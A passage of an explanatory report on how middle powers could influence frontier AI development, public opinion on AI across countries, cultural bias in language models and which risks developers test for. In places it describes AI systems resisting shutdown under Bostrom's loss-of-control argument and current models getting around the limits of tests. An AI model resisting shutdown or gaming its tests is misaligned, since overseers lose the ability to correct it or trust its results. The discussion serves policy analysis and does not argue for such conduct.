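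The Dutch are using their influence to keep the right to sell ASML's chipmaking machines. A coalition against superintelligence would need them to refuse sales, including those to the Taiwanese company that makes chips for American AI developers. ASML has its own reasons to object. In 2025 it became the largest shareholder in Mistral, the leading French AI company, and both firms signed a letter asking the European Union to delay its AI law.

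### Taiwanese and Korean chips, Japanese materials

Taiwan could do more damage than the Netherlands, and much sooner. If it stopped TSMC's exports, Nvidia and Google would lose most of their supply of new AI chips within weeks. Taiwan tried something similar on a small scale in September 2025, when it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa in a quarrel over its diplomatic office there. It suspended them two days later. Taiwan is extremely unlikely to cut off the United States, because it buys its main weapons from America and would need American help if China invaded. TSMC is also building factories in Arizona, which will gradually reduce American dependence on the island.

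The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor in an AI chip. The third supplier, Micron, is American, but it could not quickly replace the other two. If South Korea used this as leverage, Washington could respond with tariffs or refuse to let American equipment reach the large factories that both Korean companies run in China.

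Japanese companies make around 90% of the world's photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that chipmakers put on silicon before printing a circuit. Japan has used this position as leverage once, in July 2019, when it tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other chemicals to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. Koreans boycotted Japanese goods, Korean companies found other suppliers or made the chemicals themselves, and chip production continued. By the time Japan lifted the controls in 2023, it had permanently lost some customers.

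That case suggests that a supplier can use such a threat about once before its customers start looking for alternatives. ORF Middle East's *ASML bottleneck* makes the same point about China, which has progressed towards its own EUV prototype under export controls. The paper recommends combining Japanese materials, Korean manufacturing, Emirati capital and Indian talent to reduce dependence on ASML. Middle powers are not a natural bloc, since some would like to break the Dutch monopoly that others hope to use as leverage.

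### Gulf data centres

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia offer energy, land and money. American and Emirati companies are building a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, and OpenAI is to use part of it. If the Emirates refused to switch it on, OpenAI would lose capacity and have to build elsewhere at greater expense. But the chips need American export licences, so the US government could stop further shipments. Gulf funds also own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, though a minority investor can rarely halt a training run.

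These countries also rely on American protection, and data centres give them more to defend. Drones damaged Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during the war with Iran.

### The European market

The EU's AI Act is the strongest legal tool any middle power has. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that every frontier model passes. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, secure the model's weights and report serious incidents. A code of practice for complying with the Act lists loss of control as one of four risks that companies must assess. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model, order its withdrawal from the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. For Google's parent company, which had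 revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, the maximum fine would be around $12 billion.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but Meta refused. Companies have complied with many European laws before because they want to keep selling to the EU's 450 million mostly well-off customers.

The Act is weak on superintelligence because its duties mostly depend on a company placing a model on the European market. The code also calls for companies to assess risks during development. But a company could keep its best model largely outside the Act by using it only for its own research and selling Europeans a weaker one. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain similarly keeps its internal systems from the British government.

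The United States has already begun to retaliate, though over other digital laws. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports for countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. That December the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, from entry over Europe's rules on online platforms. Companies can also retaliate by releasing products late in Europe or not at all.

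### State testing bodies

Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea all have public bodies that test AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute is the best funded and has examined many frontier models before release. Its findings can embarrass a company, warn other governments and show engineers what to fix. It cannot block a release, though, and a company that disliked its reports could stop sending it models.

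The European Commission's AI Office, by contrast, has the legal power to demand access but less experience of testing. If British testers worked for the AI Office on particular cases, a company could not end the examination by withdrawing its cooperation. The governments would have to agree on who could see the results, and American officials might object that two foreign authorities were inspecting their country's most valuable software.

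### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting where governments and companies agreed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments at signing: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The ten companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society groups also backed the call, including LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation.

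Of the companies that signed Macron's Paris Call, only Anthropic and OpenAI clearly train models at the frontier. Synthesia, for example, makes video avatars, and Black Forest Labs makes image generators. Google, Meta and the Chinese AI companies did not sign. The American and Chinese governments did not sign either, though US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

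The list had grown by the next day. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company. The Dutch version also adds one word, "verification", to the Canadian version's call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management.

The declaration has three parts. In the first, signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; and "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". They agree to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and to create a shared public repository.

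The second part deals with responsibility. Developers commit to disclosing their models' abilities and known risks, and to supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models, including during training and internal use. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

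The third part is about warnings. Signatories recognise the value of promptly sharing information about serious cyber incidents and failures of control, and governments commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The promise on shutdown is the most useful for addressing superintelligence risk, because it covers the internal models that the AI Act largely misses. But it applies only to operations "within their control", so it would not cover a model that had copied itself to someone else's servers or open weights that other people had downloaded. The declaration also sets no level of danger at which training must stop, which leaves each company to decide when to use the shutdown mechanism.

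Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the Call lacks enforcement power. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Scott, 2026) notes that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the commitments. Companies commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this adds little where those authorities have set none.

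### What the first six signatories control

| Government | Most relevant lever | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's machines | American parts and licences; slow effect |
| France | Authority over Mistral; a veto in the UN Security Council | Mistral trails the frontier; the US and China also have vetoes |
| Canada | Sites and electricity for data centres; authority over Cohere | Companies can build elsewhere; Cohere trails the frontier |
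| Norway | A state fund with shares in most big technology companies; hydropower | Small stakes, often with little voting power |
| Finland | Sites for data centres | Companies can build elsewhere |
| Bahrain | An Amazon cloud region; a Security Council seat until the end of 2027 | It hosts the US Navy's Fifth Fleet and relies on it |

Of the six, only the Netherlands controls something that frontier developers could not replace within a few years. France, Finland and the Netherlands vote on EU law, but the Commission, which did not sign, enforces the AI Act against frontier models.

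The later signatories changed this more than one would expect from their number. Japan brought its chip materials, and Britain brought its testing institute. Britain also has legal authority over Google DeepMind's London headquarters, though Google did not join. According to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026), Britain wants to raise international AI norms at the G20 in 2027, where the United States and China would both take part.

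### Singapore, Japan and South Korea

The Asian middle powers mostly share Europe's worries about advanced AI but not its preference for heavy penalties. Singapore's main contribution is a list of research topics, the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. It came out of a meeting Singapore held in April 2025 with more than a hundred people from eleven countries, including researchers from American companies and Chinese universities. The Consensus sorts the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. Its topics include how to control a very powerful AI that might actively undermine that control.

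The Consensus rests on the idea that rivals can share some safety research without giving away an advantage, much as competing airlines share information about accidents. It is not binding, but it drew in researchers from both the United States and China, whereas the Paris Call failed to draw in both governments. Singapore has reason to stay on good terms with both countries, since it trades heavily with China and buys its fighter aircraft from the United States.

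In May 2025, Japan passed an AI law intended mainly to promote AI research and use. It lets the government investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but contains no fines. Japan also used its 2023 G7 presidency to start the Hiroshima process, which produced a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI. The code's list of risks to assess includes models that copy themselves or train other models, and companies can publish reports on how they follow the code.

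South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, looks more European. Developers must manage the risks of very large models, and some foreign companies must appoint a local representative. But the safety duties apply only from 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the European threshold, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. Such a fine would be negligible for a frontier company, but the company might still comply to keep its Korean business customers.

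Canada has moved away from the European model. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a broad AI bill introduced in 2022 was criticised as vague and died when Parliament closed in January 2025. The government now pursues domestic computing capacity, laws against specific harms, and coalitions on particular issues. Carney still describes the lack of global rules as an "enormous risk", mentioning dangers to the economy, democracy and human dignity as well as biological ones (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’*, 2026).

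### A treaty that middle powers could start

Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) seven weeks before the Paris Call. Leaders of twenty countries and the European Commission signed it, including those of Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories want companies' safety protocols to include mandatory testing before deployment, and they ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

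This goes further on institutions than the later Paris Call, which sets no threshold at which governments must meet. It also has wider support, including in Africa. But no company signed it, France and Britain are absent, and it promises only to explore an institution, which falls well short of a treaty.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have the United States and China lead. A more radical proposal has middle powers begin without them. Members would accept inspections and limits on AI research, and then put pressure on everyone else in stages:

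1. They stop selling AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and stop buying those countries' AI services.
2. If an outsider crosses an agreed red line in its research, all members impose sanctions together, rising to complete economic isolation.
3. In extreme cases, members treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. Acting together is meant to spread the harm from retaliation among members, and each new member increases the disadvantage of staying out. Eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other.

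The population condition is harder to meet than it looks. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada produce more than a quarter of the world's output but have only about 9% of its people. The nine governments on the Dutch list of Paris signatories have roughly 14% of output and 4% of the population. The EU and India together would just meet both conditions, as would the EU and all of Africa. A treaty "led by middle powers" would therefore depend on the governments that put development and access first, which would want something in return.

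Washington could also induce members to leave one at a time. It might offer Japan cheaper chips or threaten South Korea's car exports, and the first country to leave would get the best deal. Heavy penalties for leaving would help only if the remaining members were willing to impose them on a friendly country. The clause on self-defence is even weaker. The UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and few governments would accept that a training run is one. Invoking the clause would also mean, for most of the likely members, threatening the United States, which defends them.

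Supporters can fairly answer that governments have never faced a threat like this and that a country convinced it might be destroyed would make large sacrifices. The plan depends on that conviction. Its designers also concede that sanctions may stop working once a superpower believes that superintelligence is close and would bring total victory. If the shortest forecasts are right, this could happen before the members finish negotiating.

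### Building capacity at home

Other advisers think middle powers should focus on their own AI. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI" strategies, which let a country influence, develop and use AI in line with its own interests. Among other things, it recommends becoming indispensable in a single part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has. Leicht's *A roadmap for AI middle powers* similarly advises governments to find a sector that stands between AI progress and its real-world effects, and to build economic and foreign policy around it.

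Middle powers cannot match the leaders' spending on AI. Five American companies plan to spend over $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*. The paper recommends that middle powers pool their efforts and concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where security and control matter more than price. In Canada, Meta has committed C$13 billion to one data centre in Alberta, while the government has committed C$2 billion to computing power for the whole country. The Atlas Institute (2025) thinks complete sovereignty is unachievable and praises Singapore for focusing on niche uses of AI.

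Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, also advises middle powers against building frontier models. It wants them to use America's need for allies against China to secure access to the best systems. Meanwhile, it says, they should build factories, robots and batteries, which will become more valuable as AI improves, and those with nuclear weapons should keep them secure. The next step in its plan is to make sure that any superintelligence refuses to crush middle powers. This could protect Canada if the American government controlled a superintelligence, but not if nobody controlled it.

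National capacity has the same limitation. A French or Korean model some way behind the frontier is worth paying for because it could keep hospitals running if Washington cut off access to American models, but it would not stop an American company from losing control of a stronger one. If the French or Korean model caught up, it would add another competitor to the race. Governments can fund public computing and support a treaty at the same time, but a country that hopes to own a frontier company will find it harder to vote for limits on training. France, Germany and Italy showed this in late 2023, when they tried to soften the AI Act's rules for large models, partly to protect Mistral and a German rival.

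### Dependence on the United States

European customers buy around 70% of their cloud computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A US law, the Cloud Act, can require these companies to hand over data they hold abroad, which the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge describes as a source of US leverage. Many "sovereign" projects also rely on American chips. South Korea, which wants to be one of the world's top three AI powers, announced in October 2025 that its government and companies would get more than 260,000 Nvidia chips.

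These countries depend on the United States even more deeply for defence. The Netherlands, Norway, Finland and Japan have all bought American F-35 fighters, which need American software and spare parts. Tens of thousands of American troops are stationed in Japan and South Korea. In March 2025 Washington stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, and European ministers concluded that American support could be withdrawn. France is the main exception among the Paris signatories, with its own fighters and an independent nuclear force.

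Washington is willing to use economic pressure against its allies. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs for opposing his plans for Greenland. They included four of the six original Paris signatories: Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. He dropped the threat within a week, after the Europeans had discussed retaliating together. This is some evidence that acting jointly works, although unease in financial markets probably also helped.

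These countries are too dependent on the United States to force it to give up superintelligence, at least while its government wants to stay ahead. They have a better chance with demands that are easier to accept than to fight. For example, the EU could require any company selling AI in Europe to tell the Commission when it starts using a more capable model for its own research. An American company would lose very little by complying, and the US government would have to decide whether to start a trade war over a notification requirement. The demand would be harder to refuse if Britain, Japan and South Korea made it in the same month.

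## Whether people in different regions fear different things from AI

A joint demand by Britain, Japan and South Korea will last longer if their citizens have the same fears about AI. Whether people in different regions share fears also matters to critics of the US-centred debate. If people in Lagos, Seoul and Chicago fear much the same things, bringing more regions into the debate would change who takes part more than what is said. If their fears differ, a debate run by people in one region will probably leave some of them out. Surveys do find differences, but few cover superintelligence, and their results often conflict on which countries are most worried.

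### Surveys of the public

The best-documented comparison comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports interviews with 28,333 adults in 24 countries and 5,023 in the United States. Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

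Half of Americans were mainly concerned about AI, the same share as in Italy and higher than in any Asian or African country surveyed. But income and geography explain the results poorly. Brazilians (48%) were almost as likely as Americans to be mainly concerned, while Germans (29%) were slightly less likely than Kenyans (31%). Lower concern didn't mean enthusiasm, since Israel and South Korea were the only countries surveyed where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned.

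A newer Pew survey of 37 countries found a clearer split by income. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that people there are also more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect job losses. In the United States, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of respondents were mainly concerned in June, up from 37% in 2021.

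Gallup also polled 37 countries and got a more positive result. In 34 of them, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). But *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports high levels of worry in Western countries. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West" because people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to fear more for the future, as *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) explains.

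Concern about jobs may explain these countries' worry better than their use of AI, which is probably not the cause. In Pew's 2025 survey, people online almost constantly were more likely than others to be excited about AI. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a June 2026 poll by the British firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Respondents in advanced economies were generally the most pessimistic, and especially worried that AI would replace white-collar and entry-level workers. Americans and Canadians were the most negative about AI's effect on society, and Nigerians were the most positive, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

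Even within the West, YouGov found that people in English-speaking countries were more negative about AI than western Europeans. Two-thirds of Britons and Australians expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, compared with 45% in the least pessimistic country. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) also finds that distrust is greatest in the English-speaking developed world. People in these countries share much of their news and entertainment, so the debate about AI risk may have made them more anxious. Low trust in companies and governments could have had the same effect, and these polls can't separate the two.

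Pew's findings on trust are relevant to plans for a deal between the United States and China, because such a deal could leave the rules for AI to the two powers that respondents generally trusted least. In the median country in 2025, 55% trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Trust in one's own government was highest in India (89%), while Americans were almost evenly split about theirs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), using data from the polling company Ipsos, puts Americans' trust in their own government lower, at 31%.

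### Why the surveys disagree

Countries' rankings by worry about AI vary widely between surveys. In GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026), which covers 33 countries and territories, India ties with the United States for the most worry, although it had one of the lowest figures in Pew's survey. Italy came joint first in Pew's ranking but is near the bottom of GlobeScan's.

| Percentage of respondents | Mainly concerned (Pew, 2025) | Mainly excited (Pew) | Gave no answer (Pew) | Had heard nothing about AI (Pew) | Worried about AI (GlobeScan, 2026) |
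|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 40 |
| Italy | 50 | 12 | 1 | 9 | 13 |
| Brazil | 48 | 10 | 5 | 30 | 23 |
| Indonesia | 32 | 14 | 5 | 43 | 39 |
| Kenya | 31 | 17 | 9 | 49 | 34 |
| South Africa | 30 | 18 | 10 | 34 | 39 |
| Japan | 28 | 16 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 20 | 20 | 32 | 28 |
| India | 19 | 16 | 26 | 35 | 40 |
| South Korea | 16 | 22 | 1 | 21 | 21 |

About a quarter of Indians gave no answer when Pew asked whether AI made them concerned or excited. Among those who did answer, 26% were mainly concerned, compared with 51% of Americans, so the gap is smaller when non-answers are excluded, but it remains large. In Kenya, by contrast, 91% said how they felt about AI although almost half had heard nothing about it, so at least 40% of the sample must have answered without having heard of AI.

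Wording also affects the results. Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement, so someone with strong feelings of both kinds would answer "equally". Ipsos asks about the two feelings separately. In its 2025 survey of more than 23,000 people in 30 countries, about half said AI products made them nervous and about half said the products made them excited, so many people evidently felt both.

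Translation also makes answers harder to compare across countries. The English word "concerned" can mean either worried or merely attentive, while the Spanish *preocupado* is closer to "worried". Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question that is clear in one country may confuse people in another where few have used AI. Gallup is asking about AI in more than 140 countries this year in partnership with Microsoft, which sells AI products. Survey researchers have also long found that East Asians choose middle options more often than Americans do. In a Pew survey, 61% of South Koreans and 55% of Japanese said they were equally concerned and excited, so their low figures for concern may partly reflect this habit.

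Online surveys probably make poorer countries look more optimistic about AI than they are. Ipsos interviews most people online and warns that its samples in countries such as Brazil and South Africa are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. Okolo and Raji report that only 37% of people in Africa use the internet. Pew, which interviewed people face to face in poorer countries, found that people with less education were generally more concerned about AI, and these are the people online surveys are most likely to miss.

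The 2021 poll cited by Anthony and colleagues found the most distrust in lower-income countries, the reverse of the 2026 pattern. Timing could explain this, because the poll predates ChatGPT and American concern has risen sharply since then. The figures can vary for so many reasons that a difference of five or ten points between two countries means little. The finding that Americans are more worried than most Asian and African publics is firmer, because Pew, Gallup and Public First all support it with different questions, although GlobeScan's figures for India, Indonesia and South Africa are an exception.

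### Extinction and loss of control

General worry about AI is a poor measure of fear about superintelligence, because someone who expects AI to take their job may never have thought about whether it could escape human control. Public First's poll is the best cross-national evidence. Loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security.

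That suggests people outside San Francisco also think about loss of control. But the combined result could hide large differences between countries, and it doesn't show what people meant. Some may have been thinking of a superintelligence that resists shutdown, and others of a bank's software that refuses a loan when nobody at the bank can overrule it.

Surveys that mention extinction are mostly American. In a September 2026 poll, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). People may call a risk "moderate" without having a particular probability in mind, though, and extinction isn't necessarily Americans' main worry about AI. *People around the world see a winner on AI*, an article about the Public First poll, reports that Americans worried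 most about misinformation, deepfakes and job losses.

The concern is also older than ChatGPT. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier surveys, describes existential risk as a notable fear, though less common than job losses or privacy violations. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe found that 34% expected high-level machine intelligence to be harmful, including 12% who thought it could be extremely bad, possibly causing human extinction.

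In April 2023, Zeng Yi's Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing asked 566 people in China about the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause. About 27% supported it, while between 51% and 61% of respondents in American polls that spring supported a pause. However, about 91% of the Chinese respondents wanted every large model used in public services to follow an ethics and safety framework. The comparison is rough because the Chinese sample was small and unrepresentative and the pollsters worded their questions differently, and it is better evidence about support for a pause than about fear of AI.

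### Whether fear of AI is an elite export

Polls suggest that fear of AI is not confined to elites, although some critics believe American elites invented it and exported it. In July 2023, 70% of American voters polled by YouGov agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A year later, only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Harvard students are among the most elite young Americans, so their lower agreement also counts against the idea that only elites fear AI, although a student survey of that size is weak evidence.

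The public could still have learned the fear from AI leaders. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, interprets the September poll as a sign that Americans believe those leaders' warnings. The question about a global priority is also easy to agree with, because respondents don't have to give up another priority.

Any attempt by American experts to spread fear of AI abroad has had limited success in India and Nigeria. Public First found fear of losing control of AI across the 15 countries it surveyed, but people there may have got it from Hollywood, local news or their own experience of software. Pollsters could learn much more by asking representative samples in twenty or thirty countries the same questions about extinction and loss of control, and by asking where people first heard of the danger.

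### What researchers expect

The best-known regional gap among experts is about timing. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia put the chance at 50% within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had taken theirs in North America. The gap between China (28 years) and the United States (76 years) was even wider.

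Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had studied in China expected very powerful AI sooner than those who had studied in the United States, which suggests that belief in such AI is not peculiar to Americans. But many of the graduates of Chinese universities worked in the United States, and expecting powerful AI soon doesn't mean fearing it.

The gap had narrowed by 2023, when Grace's team surveyed 2,778 researchers. Those who had studied in Asia expected such machines roughly a decade earlier than everyone else. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of all respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Many researchers now expect such machines sooner than they did then, so the survey is more useful for comparing regions than for predicting dates.

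There are few separate surveys of researchers working in China, and the Chinese scientists who sign international statements on loss of control are not a random sample of their colleagues. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, suggests another reason to be careful with regional comparisons. The experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for Bostrom's claim that almost any goal gives a system reason to resist shutdown. Much of the writing on this idea is in English, so a researcher in São Paulo might worry less than one in Berkeley because nobody nearby discusses it. The concern could also come first, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

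### Whose values language models reflect

Even if people everywhere feared the same things, they might want different things from an AI that worked as intended. Several studies have tested whose opinions language models express. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic used 2,556 multiple-choice questions from Pew and the World Values Survey, an academic project that polls people worldwide. They compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries.

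When Durmus and colleagues asked a language model to answer as someone from a particular country would, its answers moved closer to those of people in that country, but sometimes by repeating stereotypes. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not reliably bring the answers closer to those of people who speak these languages. So a company can't assume that a model reflects views in Turkey because it answers in Turkish.

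Two other studies found a similar pattern. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues found that the further a country was from the United States culturally, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people (a correlation of −0.70). In *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (2024), Yan Tao and colleagues compared five OpenAI models with survey data from 107 countries and found that the models' answers were most like those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt brought the three newest models closer to its people's answers for 71% to 81% of countries, but it didn't help for the rest, and users have to know to do it.

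All these results come from models more than two years old. The method is also open to serious objection, because Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that small changes in how they presented a question could alter a model's apparent culture by more than the real differences between countries. The Western tilt is probably real, since several teams found it and Anthony and colleagues note that OpenAI itself has reported a US bias. But a claim that a particular model is, say, closer to Sweden than to Canada deserves little weight.

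Governments and companies elsewhere have responded by building their own models. Anthony and colleagues count at least six developed in India by 2024, and the SEA-LION model covers eleven languages used in Southeast Asia. These models may serve local users better, but the countries that build them still have little influence over the frontier systems that might become superintelligent.

### Ubuntu and Confucian accounts

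Some philosophers think an advanced AI should start from different values. Ubuntu is a southern African idea that people often sum up as "a person is a person through other persons". Sabelo Mhlambi, in *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), argues that Western accounts of AI treat reasoning as what makes someone a person, which makes it easy to judge people by how well they fit a calculation. Mhlambi holds that people become fully human through their relationships, and that AI should strengthen those relationships. On this view, a system that concentrates data and wealth in a few companies harms them even if it works perfectly.

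Thaddeus Metz, who teaches in South Africa, argues in *African Reasons Why Artificial Intelligence Should Not Maximize Utility* (2021) that a system designed to maximise total well-being might advise a woman to send her savings to strangers who need the money more than her parents do. He thinks this would be wrong because African moral traditions give special weight to family, as well as to human dignity and the rights of groups. He adds that people from many other traditions would agree.

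JeeLoo Liu, a philosopher in California, proposes three rules for robots in *Confucian Robotic Ethics*. A robot should first fulfil its assigned role. When it has another option, it should avoid doing to people what they would most dislike. It should also help people become morally better and refuse to help with immoral projects. The third rule is the most unusual, since AI companies mostly promise to make people richer, healthier or more productive. It would be hard to apply across countries, because people disagree about what moral improvement means, and a government could use the rule to justify a system that lectures its critics.

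Governments have adopted some of this language. Okolo and Raji report that the African Union's AI strategy recognises Ubuntu and treats the loss of African knowledge and cultural identity as a risk. But these philosophers don't speak for everyone in their regions. Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi argued in *The End of Ubuntu* (2013) that Ubuntu had become a project of South Africa's new elite with little connection to how people now live. Many Africans would look to Christianity or Islam before Ubuntu for guidance on what an AI should do.

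Bing Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China centre, thinks philosophy helps explain why many Chinese thinkers are less alarmed by superintelligence. According to Song, the Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist traditions don't set humans above the rest of nature, so something more intelligent seems less of an affront. GlobeScan's low figures for China (13%) and Japan (12%) fit this account. But the figure for Italy, where these traditions have had little influence, was also 13%, and the figure for Singapore, which has a large Chinese population, was 30%. Decades of fast economic growth could explain Chinese optimism about technology at least as well.

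### Values and loss of control

None of this undermines Bostrom's basic argument about loss of control, which covers admirable goals too. Suppose a laboratory in Johannesburg built a superintelligence and gave it the goal of strengthening communities. If the system expected to do this better than the people who would replace it, it would have a reason to resist being switched off. Chinese and American models already show some of the same failures, such as getting around the limits of a test, which suggests that the problem comes more from how developers train these systems than from whose opinions the systems express.

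Metz's argument is still of some use to designers. A system that pursues one quantity without limit is the classic example of a dangerous superintelligence, so people who reject maximisation on moral grounds would also avoid building that kind of system. Some Western safety researchers reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. Stuart Russell, for example, wants machines to remain uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to accept correction. Liu's first rule could also help if a robot's assigned role included accepting correction. But developers would still have to train a very capable system to follow such a rule even when breaking it was advantageous, and no philosophical tradition has a method for doing that.

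These traditions matter more to the question of whose goals a controlled system would serve, and they also raise the question of who should control it. The usual definition of loss of control doesn't specify who must be able to correct an AI system or shut it down. If a company in San Francisco can switch off a system and the Kenyan government cannot, engineers might say the system is under control, but Kenyans who depend on it could reasonably disagree.

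Mhlambi's account would also count some slower changes as harm. If people came to rely on machines for the advice, care and company they once gave one another, their relationships could weaken even if somebody could still turn the machines off. Tests of whether a model resists shutdown would not detect this weakening.

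## Which dangers are tested for, and who is exposed to them

Researchers mostly test for dangers already on a list. The most influential list is in the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026. This edition keeps the three broad categories that Segun and colleagues borrowed for their African agenda, but covers fewer subjects.

| Category | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
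|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical attacks | Much the same, with more on crime |
| Malfunctions | Unreliability, bias, loss of control | Unreliability, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Jobs, the global gap in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy, copyright | Jobs, human autonomy |

Six subjects no longer have their own sections because the new edition was narrowed to risks that emerge as AI becomes more capable. This is a sensible choice for a document meant for busy ministers. But four of them, bias, market concentration, the environment and the research gap, are among the subjects that critics in the Global South raise most often. The new edition has no obvious place for electronic waste in Accra or for African dependence on a few foreign cloud companies.

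### From a category to a test

A company's own framework has more direct effects, because the company uses it to decide which test results could delay a release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. Harms that build up slowly, such as water shortages near data centres, will usually fail the last condition.

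OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Deaths and injuries count equally wherever they occur, but economic damage in a poorer country is less likely to reach the threshold. Kenya's annual output is roughly $130 billion, so an attack that wiped out a year of it would fall below the economic threshold. This probably makes little practical difference, because OpenAI uses the definition to choose which abilities to test, and a test of hacking skill is the same whoever the victim might be.

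The companies also disagree about which dangers to track. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation that September. Segun and colleagues would keep persuasion on the list, and say that deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened ethnic conflict during Ethiopia's Tigray war. That war ended in November 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so ordinary posts written by people probably caused most of the harm. Their worry is still reasonable, because today's models write far more convincingly than the models of that time.

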